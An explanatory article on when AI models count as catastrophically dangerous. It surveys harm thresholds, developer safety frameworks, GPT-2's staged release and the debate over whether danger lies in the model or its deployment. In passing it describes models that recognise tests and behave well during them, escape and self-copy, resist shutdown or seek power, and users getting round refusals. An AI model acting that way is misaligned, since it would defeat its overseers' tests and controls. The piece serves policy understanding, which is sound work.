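# When an AI model counts as catastrophically dangerous rather than merely harmful

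## Harm, catastrophe and the terms needed to tell them apart

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to perform tasks such as writing text or code. Many models do harm. People use them to commit fraud, break into computers and make sexual images of others without consent, and some chatbots reinforce the harmful beliefs of vulnerable users. Developers, researchers and lawmakers treat a small number of models as more serious because those models could cause a catastrophe or help a person cause one.

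In this field, catastrophic harm means harm above a stated threshold of deaths, injuries or financial losses, usually from one event. The threshold varies between sources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses when they questioned 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

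Classing a model as catastrophically dangerous has practical consequences. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do about them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability needs strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI reserves this treatment for risks of "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It handles lesser harms by other means. Google similarly uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* for severe harms and its other safety practices for lesser ones.

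The lesser harms are common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users and that misuse for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material has grown steeply. So it is fair to ask why the strictest rules should apply to harms that have mostly not happened.

### Why total harm does not settle the question

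Suppose model A contributes to 20 separate deaths a year, by giving a wrong drug dose in one case and encouraging a suicidal user in another. Model B has killed nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling one event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, that kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so B's expected toll is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year, half of A's.

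If models are ranked by expected harm, A is the more worrying one. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks this way, by impact weighted by likelihood. Yet most of the criteria that developers and lawmakers use would apply to B but not to A.

Part of the reason is that B's record tells us little about its risk. Over ten years A kills about 200 people, while B has a 99 percent chance of killing no one. If B's true yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 500, its expected toll would equal A's, but it would still have a 98 percent chance of killing no one in ten years. A's figure comes from counting deaths, so the ranking by expected harm depends on B's, which is somebody's estimate of how an attack might go and can barely be checked against experience. If that estimate is too low by a factor of two, the two models have the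 same expected toll. If it is too low by a factor of ten, B's expected toll is five times A's.

Many people who work on these risks also treat severity as important in its own right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that an unlikely but very severe event "can be just as worrying" as a likely one.

The developers' own criteria are more specific. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that belong in a safety framework:

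- the model adds risk beyond what existing tools already allow
- the harm could be severe and large in scale
- a credible pathway leads to it, even if an unlikely one
- the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible, typically without adequate warning

OpenAI's five criteria largely overlap with these. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

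A and B differ most plainly in size. Hospitals, courts and the developer can deal one at a time with 20 deaths spread over a year, but 10,000 deaths at once may overwhelm the institutions that would normally respond. The Forum quotes a definition from FEMA, the US emergency agency, that lists severe disruption of government functions as one mark of a catastrophic incident.

Each of A's deaths is irreversible, so irreversibility separates catastrophe from mere harm only if it means that nobody can stop the process once it has begun. A's developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a pathogen that is already spreading. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, pose the same problem, because a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot recall the copies. Speed makes matters worse by leaving no time to respond, but OpenAI does not require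 it. The "or" in its last criterion means that a slow harm also qualifies if no feasible measure could remedy it.

A and B also differ in how much the developer can learn from their failures. A fails about once every 18 days, and the developer learns something each time, whereas B's first failure is the catastrophe. Failed attacks and near misses might give some warning, but a developer cannot count on them. If a catastrophe ends humanity's prospects, nobody is left to apply the lesson, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) connects this with some researchers' view that preventing unlikely disasters deserves priority alongside work on present harms. OpenAI accepts a milder version of this point when it says that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized".

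One of OpenAI's criteria, that a harm be measurable, has little to do with whether the harm is catastrophic. Measurability depends on the state of testing, and a capability could threaten thousands of lives before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some such capabilities in a separate group for further research, so a capability's absence from the main list is weak evidence that it is safe.

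### Harm that is large but spread out

A would not meet the single-event test even if it caused 20,000 separate deaths a year, a thousand times its original toll. Its expected harm would then be 2,000 times B's, but no single incident would come near a floor of 50 deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a floor of thousands of deaths without requiring that they occur in a single incident, but A would probably not meet its "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because A's harm accumulates slowly and the developer could fix it.

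Many experts regard spread-out harm as potentially catastrophic. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For each risk, the experts judged how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and the harm did not have to come from one event. False information ranked among the five most severe risks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent for inequality and unemployment, and also for environmental harm, even assuming that society takes practical steps against them. These figures need some discounting because they record beliefs, and because the researchers warn that the anchors they used to define severity may not be equivalent. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion across the world economy over five years was enough to count as catastrophic,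 and the financial loss seems a much lower bar.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and object to defining AI safety as a field concerned with catastrophic risks from future systems. They call this boundary arbitrary because small and large harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar social harms, such as the erosion of democratic processes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition would push other work aside regardless of its merits and would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice that critics call safety-washing. They would still fund work on catastrophe wherever it promises to reduce harm more than the alternatives do.

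The argument is stronger against a definition of the field than against a rule for releasing models. A developer can demand extra safeguards for B and still spend heavily on making A safer, which is roughly what OpenAI and Google say they do. But if the developer's ordinary policies are weak, a model like A can go on killing people while the developer truthfully reports that the model is below every catastrophic threshold.

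### The basic terms

The definitions below mostly follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the examples, which again use model B, the 1 in 1,000 chance is its risk before any safeguards.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | B's ability to guide someone in making a pathogen |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths |
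| Capability | What a model can do, and how well, under specific conditions | B can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure |
| Propensity | What a model tends to do | B usually answers dangerous questions from anyone who claims to be a student |
| Safeguards | Measures that reduce the risk from a model | A filter that blocks answers about making a virus more contagious |
| Uplift | How much a model improves someone's chance of causing a harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have | Novices succeed in 2 attempts out of 100 with a search engine and in 10 out of 100 with B |
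| Marginal risk | The risk a model adds to what already exists, including rival models | Close to zero if a free rival already gives the same help |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | Safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, so 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 10,000 |

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes hazard from risk, which people often conflate, by laying out a chain for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The capability comes at the start of the chain and harms no one by itself, and the same knowledge of biology is also used in medical research.

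The likelihood of the rest of the chain depends partly on the model's propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats tests of both capability and propensity as necessary, since capability is what a system could do and propensity affects how likely it is to do it. In deliberate misuse, the attacker supplies the intent, and the model's propensity matters mainly because it affects whether the model complies or refuses. Propensity matters far more when the concern is that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

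Uplift and marginal risk can differ for the same model because they depend on different comparisons. In the table, B raises a novice's odds fivefold compared with a search engine, but it adds almost no risk if an equally helpful rival is free to download. A developer can therefore consistently report a large uplift and a small marginal risk. The results depend a good deal on the baseline, and OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed.

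### Four things that can be called dangerous

A statement that "the model is dangerous" may be about a capability, a trained model, a system with its safeguards, or a deployment.

A capability is an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, considered apart from any product. A trained model is a particular program that may or may not have that ability. Google defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as the levels at which models may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", meaning before protections are added. A system combines one or more models with other components, including filters, a user interface and tools such as web access. Deployment makes the system available for use, either externally to customers or the public, or internally to the developer's own staff.

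Model B can be dangerous in one of these senses and acceptable in another. Its weapons-related ability is dangerous wherever it occurs. Because the bare model has that ability, it crosses a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. With good filters and monitoring, the system may leave a residual risk that its developer accepts. Offering that system to a few dozen vetted vaccine researchers is very different from opening it to the public. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the distinction between model and system nearly disappears, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

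Components can also add danger. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access" and treated the safeguards for release as a separate question.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers tend to ask first whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm and then, if it does, whether safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further. Researchers disagree about whether the formal threshold should apply to the model or to its deployment.

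### The usual domains

Four kinds of danger recur in the developers' frameworks.

Biological and chemical weapons are the standard case, and B is modelled on them. The fear is that a model could give people with little training an ability that used to require experts or a state. Casper and colleagues report that models have already surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of relevant knowledge, and that users can consistently get round the models' safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons are often grouped with biological and chemical ones but receive less attention. OpenAI points out that fissile material is hard to obtain and that much of the knowledge is classified, which also prevents people outside government from fully studying the risk.

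Cyberattack covers finding software flaws and using them against critical systems, possibly many at once. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Defenders can use the same ability to repair the flaws, so the danger depends heavily on whether they do so before attackers exploit them.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. There is no historical precedent for this, and OpenAI describes most of its risk levels in this domain as exploratory.

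Automated AI research is the least direct of the four dangers, because speeding up the development of better models does not itself kill anyone. The concern is that new capabilities and their risks would appear faster than people could test for them or build safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level for this domain includes a lasting fivefold speed-up over 2024, enough to compress a generation of model improvement into about four weeks. The Frontier Model Forum puts this danger and loss of control in the same category, autonomous behaviour, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks it separately.

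The list varies across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research organisation METR, singles out NVIDIA and Cohere for emphasising risks specific to particular uses of AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI says that monitoring a model after release may suit this risk better than testing it beforehand.

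## From GPT-2 to the first numerical definitions, 2019–2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it. The decision started an argument about when a model is too dangerous to release, but OpenAI did not say how much harm would be too much. Researchers and developers began to define that amount in numbers in 2023.

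### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening for a page or more, although it sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water. On topics common in its training data, it wrote reasonable text about half the time.

OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 could be used maliciously to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only the smallest of four versions. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

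OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI initially reported slightly lower figures for the three smaller versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Size first reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
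| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI later described the whole sequence of GPT-2 releases as a "staged release", but according to MIT Technology Review it adopted that plan only in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

The delay gave OpenAI time to check whether its fears were justified. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that monitoring of public forums had found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about criminal groups and state agencies, which do not plan in public, as the researchers acknowledged.

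Tests of GPT-2's abilities were less reassuring. In August OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, so the result applies to GPT-2 working with a human editor. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it picked up the ideology fairly quickly.

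Fake text was also hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output with about 95 percent accuracy, but OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need 99.9 percent or more. If a 95 percent detector errs equally often on human and machine text, it will wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts it checks.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had found little misuse and many good uses, such as completing computer code, and withholding the model was achieving less and less. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. In today's terms, this is an argument from marginal risk. OpenAI had concluded that anyone determined to have such a model could get one, not that GPT-2 was harmless.

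The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay on fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have done so. Other critics pointed out that Photoshop had long made fakery possible. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

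Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar news-writing model called GROVER, made a more technical argument for openness. They found that GROVER was good at spotting its own output and argued that releasing large models would therefore help defenders. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release helps attackers too. They also found that a detector based on a model that cannot write text outperformed one based on a GPT-2 model of the same capacity, which weakens the case for releasing the generator as a defence.

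Staged release still has some supporters, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it works only while the developer controls the weights. When Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with the image model Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

In 2019, OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could contribute to fraud, abuse and a gradual loss of trust in what people read online. None of the harms it listed was a mass-casualty event, and it set no threshold of deaths or financial losses above which a model should stay private. The harms it feared from GPT-2 resembled those of the hypothetical model A, which come in many small pieces.

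### An older scale of catastrophe

Scholars of large disasters already had a rough scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers ranging from asteroids to AI, used the term loosely for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They explained it by example:

- An event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify.
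- An event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, does qualify, even if it spares some region of the world.

Bostrom and Cirkovic left the range between these examples vague and saw no need for an exact cut-off. Many past events exceed the higher mark, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. They described the severity of a risk by three variables: how many people it would affect, how badly, and how probable it is.

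The developers' definitions of 2023 set far lower thresholds. An event that killed 5,000 people would meet Anthropic's, although that is half the death toll of the earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic excluded. The thresholds probably differ because Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted to help society decide which global dangers deserve attention, whereas a developer has to decide whether to build or release one product, and few people would accept a product that killed 5,000 people in a single event.

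### Researchers define dangerous models

The earliest of the 2023 definitions came in May from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), researchers at several developers, universities and nonprofits. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, they wanted developers to test for "extreme" risks, those whose scale is very large even relative to how widely a model is used. They proposed measuring scale by damage (tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental loss) or by disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, or a widespread loss of power by publics and governments.

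They proposed testing each model for two things. Dangerous-capability evaluations ask whether it is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations ask whether it has the propensity to do so. Their list of capabilities has nine entries:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested
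- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape its surroundings and run copies of itself elsewhere

Alignment evaluations look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, seeking power or pursuing goals that nobody gave the model.

Shevlane and colleagues recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". A model can therefore be highly dangerous even if tests show that it behaves well. Those tests matter when a developer wants to deploy such a model, because the developer then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

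Putting capability first makes sense because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it, so a clean alignment result is weak evidence on its own. Capability results can also mislead. Researchers discovered only many months after the release of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, that prompting it to reason in steps considerably improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues still expected alignment to be harder to test than capability.

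They left out accidents caused by incompetence, such as a model giving the wrong drug dose, because ordinary accuracy tests suit those better. They also left out "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with politics, the economy and society, because testing a model reveals little about them. But their measure of scale counts a decline in public discourse as extreme harm, and many of the ways AI might cause that decline are structural and so out of scope.

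In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered which models governments should regulate before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that learn from broad data) that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. By severe risks they meant that misuse or an accident could do serious physical harm or disrupt essential functions of society worldwide.

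They gave no number and conceded that it was unclear how dangerous a capability had to be to count. Their examples were a model that lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, one with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack, one that evades human control by deception, and one that spreads highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. The last resembles what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

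Because the definition says "could", it includes models that have not been shown to have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of mid-2023 had such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Developers therefore have to test for danger before there is proof of it. The definition also covers many models that will turn out to be safe, so it is better read as a rule about who must test than as a finding about any particular model.

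The definition also excludes some models that are plainly dangerous. Researchers had already used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it had identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow systems like this to more targeted laws because they considered the harms intended or at least foreseen. They acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough to use in regulation.

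### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a catastrophe as an event that might kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". A footnote excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role. Anthropic called these important but dealt with them elsewhere, along with misinformation, bias and toxicity.

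The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms:

- **ASL-1** covered models with obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- **ASL-2** covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, for example one that gives information about bioweapons too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put its own model of the time, Claude 2, here.
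- **ASL-3** covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying themselves without human help.
- **ASL-4** had no definition yet. Anthropic's early guess included a model that had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons.

Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pausing training whenever its security measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, to avoid passing a threshold unnoticed. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin.

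A model's refusals had almost no effect on its classification. A model was ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous thing after further work costing less than 1 percent of its training, and Anthropic noted that this much work would almost certainly be enough to remove its training to refuse. Safeguards mattered when Anthropic decided whether to deploy. It could still offer an ASL-3 model to customers, but only if experts attacking the model with its protections in place failed to get help that significantly enabled a catastrophe.

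In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected to the floor itself, pointing out that Anthropic had not justified its figures and that a developer could argue for a higher floor to escape stricter rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Responsible Scaling* that a pass rate on a set of autonomy tasks is hard to translate into a risk to society. It preferred a limit on how much AI raises the probability of catastrophe.

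### OpenAI's scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals", with no number given. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* noted that the structure resembled an outline by ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, which had also helped Anthropic write its policy.

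OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated the risk in each as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN weapons, a low-risk model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A medium-risk model gave experts meaningful help. A high-risk model could let someone who had taken an introductory university course create a threat, or help an expert develop a new one. A critical-risk model could let anyone create a known threat, help an expert develop something as dangerous as the worst known agents, or complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

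Each model would receive two scores per category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI would first test versions trained for the misuse in question, without safeguards, and then repeat the tests with safeguards in place. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

If a model's score before safeguards reached high, OpenAI had to protect it better against theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards that lowered its score. If the score reached critical, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to.

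OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. The same trained model could therefore score high if offered to everyone but medium if limited to a few vetted laboratories. The final score applied to the model together with its safeguards and users.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the framework but found it vague in places and thought its critical thresholds were too high. If development stops only when a model can, for example, escape OpenAI's own security, there is little room for a late or mistaken test. OpenAI planned to forecast risk levels and prepare safeguards in advance, so the strength of the objection depends on how accurate those forecasts are.

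### Comparing the definitions

| Source | Floor | Causal test | Object judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | None | People could use the model to deceive or abuse | Each version of the model, before release |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or $10 billion and $10 trillion | None | A risk to humanity from any source |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe political disruption | Capabilities sufficient for the harm, assuming misuse or misalignment | The model's capabilities, then its propensity |
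| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | No number; significant physical harm or global disruption | The model could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities | A general-purpose model, before anyone knows its capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | The model directly causes the harm, which would not otherwise occur | The model without safeguards for its level; with them for deployment |
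| OpenAI, 2023 | "Many" people killed or severely harmed, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The risk could result in or lead to the harm | The model before and after safeguards |

The definitions imply different amounts of financial damage per death. Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures come to $1 million per death at both ends of their range, while Shevlane and colleagues' imply roughly $10 million and Anthropic's roughly $100 million. Nobody presented these figures as a price on life, but they affect which events count as catastrophic. A pathogen that killed 5,000 people would reach Anthropic's floor, but a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would not. Anthropic's floor was therefore much easier to reach with a biological weapon than with an attack on computers.

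Researchers and AI companies also disagreed about persuasion. Shevlane and colleagues, Anderljung and colleagues and OpenAI all included it among the dangerous capabilities, while Anthropic treated misinformation as a separate and lesser problem. OpenAI reasoned that a sufficiently persuasive model could swing elections or control states, a much larger harm than the spam OpenAI had worried about in 2019.

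### When a model supplies one step of several

Anthropic's requirement that a model "directly" cause the harm is hard to apply to weapons, because an attack has several steps and a person carries out most of them. Suppose an attacker must obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it, and that success would kill 5,000 people. The attacker's chances at these steps are 1 in 2, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 respectively, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If a model helps only with growing the pathogen, by finding mistakes in failed procedures, and raises the chance at that step to 1 in 5, the overall chance becomes 1 in 100.

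In announcing the policy, Anthropic gave terrorists' use of a model to create bioweapons as an example of a model directly causing devastation. "Directly" must therefore include attacks that a person decides on and carries out with a model's help, and exclude only more diffuse routes, such as an arms race that AI helps to start. If a human attacker's involvement made the harm indirect, the definition would exclude nearly all misuse.

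The other half of the test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. This is usually clear only in hindsight, and often not even then. If the model never hinders anyone, about nine in ten of the successful attacks that used it would have failed without it, but nobody could tell which ones. Helping with a necessary step is also not enough to meet the test. Every attacker needs to know how to feed a culture, but a model that explains this adds nothing if a textbook explains it equally well.

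If a competitor's model gives the same help for free, the attacker's chance of success is 1 in 100 with or without the original model, and the harm would have occurred anyway. The same is true of the competitor's model, so neither counts as responsible, even though together they raised the risk tenfold. Anthropic anticipated this problem when it set safety levels, and measured models against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but not other companies' language models, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". The ASL-3 threshold therefore covers a model that the policy's definition of catastrophe, read literally, would exclude.

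Kasirzadeh raised the opposite problem, in which several models each fall below a threshold but together exceed it. In the example, suppose three models each double the attacker's chance at a different step. Any one of them doubles the overall risk, which a developer might not consider substantial, but together they multiply it by eight. Testers who examine one model at a time will miss this unless they also consider what other tools an attacker could combine with it.

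Shevlane and colleagues' test is similarly ambiguous. If capabilities must be "sufficient" for mass death on their own, a model that helps only with growing a pathogen does not qualify. But they noted that users, other people or other AI systems can supply missing abilities, and their example of weapons acquisition includes building a bioweapon with human assistance. OpenAI avoided this ambiguity by asking whether the model's help "enables" a person with a given level of training to create a threat. Under that test, help with one step is enough if such people normally fail at that step.

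Kasirzadeh also argued that excluding indirect causes could lead developers to underestimate catastrophe, for example if AI-powered misinformation slowly destroyed trust in democratic institutions. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it is harder to turn into a rule for a single model, because no pre-release test can measure how much one model would contribute to a process that also depends on governments, media and rival developers. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating such causal chains but questioned how well anyone could predict them.

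### Which rules have changed

Both company policies of 2023 are now out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the original that October. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASLs were sets of safeguards rather than labels for models, and capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Those thresholds covered CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but autonomous replication no longer had a separate threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

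OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, changing "many individuals" to thousands and reducing the four risk levels to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It also removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The fake news and spam that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would now roughly belong there too.

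## Whether danger lies in the model or its deployment, 2024–2025

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies both began with an examination of the model itself, without its safeguards. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this focus was mostly mistaken. With a few exceptions, they wrote, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and in what setting.

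### The argument from missing context

The argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four premises:

1. The same output can be harmful or harmless, depending on what someone does with it.
2. A person who intends harm can hide that intention from the model.
3. A model that lacks this information can only help everyone who makes a given request or refuse them all.
4. Refusing them all would usually block too many legitimate uses.

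Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline, as honest colleagues' emails often do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model cannot access. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites work better because they can check the link.

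They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Information about making pathogens was already online, they say, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive without catching the disease, and spreading the result. An attacker's questions about these steps would mostly be ordinary biology questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of giving no help. Disinformation can also be true but misleading. Research they cite found that such posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then add the misleading context.

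Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in training models to refuse. They exempt from their argument outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children, and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also see a safety advantage in models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company can review an account's activity afterwards. An investigator who can read hundreds of requests, and perhaps examine the attack itself, has far more information than a model has when it answers one of them.

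They also argue that, since people can misuse any capable model, tests should give early warning of what attackers are becoming able to do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has a reason not to look very hard. If it found a danger it could not fix, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks.

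In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to attacks split into many innocent-looking tasks. A criminal's program can use a model to read public profiles, pick out likely targets and write a message, all in separate requests, and only the program contains the whole plan. A developer could give the model much more information about its users to help it infer their intentions, but that would create a new store of personal data for attackers to steal.

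### Where the argument weakens for catastrophe

The fourth premise depends on the stakes. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster, and that 1 in 10,000 questions about making a virus more contagious comes from a would-be mass murderer. The model has equally little evidence of intent in both cases. Refusing every email request would ruin the product to prevent some fraud, whereas refusing every question about contagiousness would inconvenience some virologists to prevent an attack that might kill thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar tradeoff elsewhere. A model cannot determine whether the subject of a nude image has consented, but they think it is worthwhile for developers to block all such images.

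This only works for requests that are specific to the dangerous activity, not for questions that students also ask, such as how to keep a cell culture alive. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is compatible with this view, although their title contradicts it.

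Where to put defences is a separate question from what causes the danger. In the earlier example, a model's help with growing a pathogen raises an attacker's overall chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If companies selling synthetic DNA then screen orders well enough to cut the chance of obtaining the pathogen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, the overall chance returns to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the model.

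That is a good argument for screening, but the same screening would have lowered the chance to 1 in 10,000 in a world without the model. The model makes a successful attack ten times as likely with or without screening, so in this example the multiplier depends on what the model can do, even though the total risk depends heavily on the model's surroundings.

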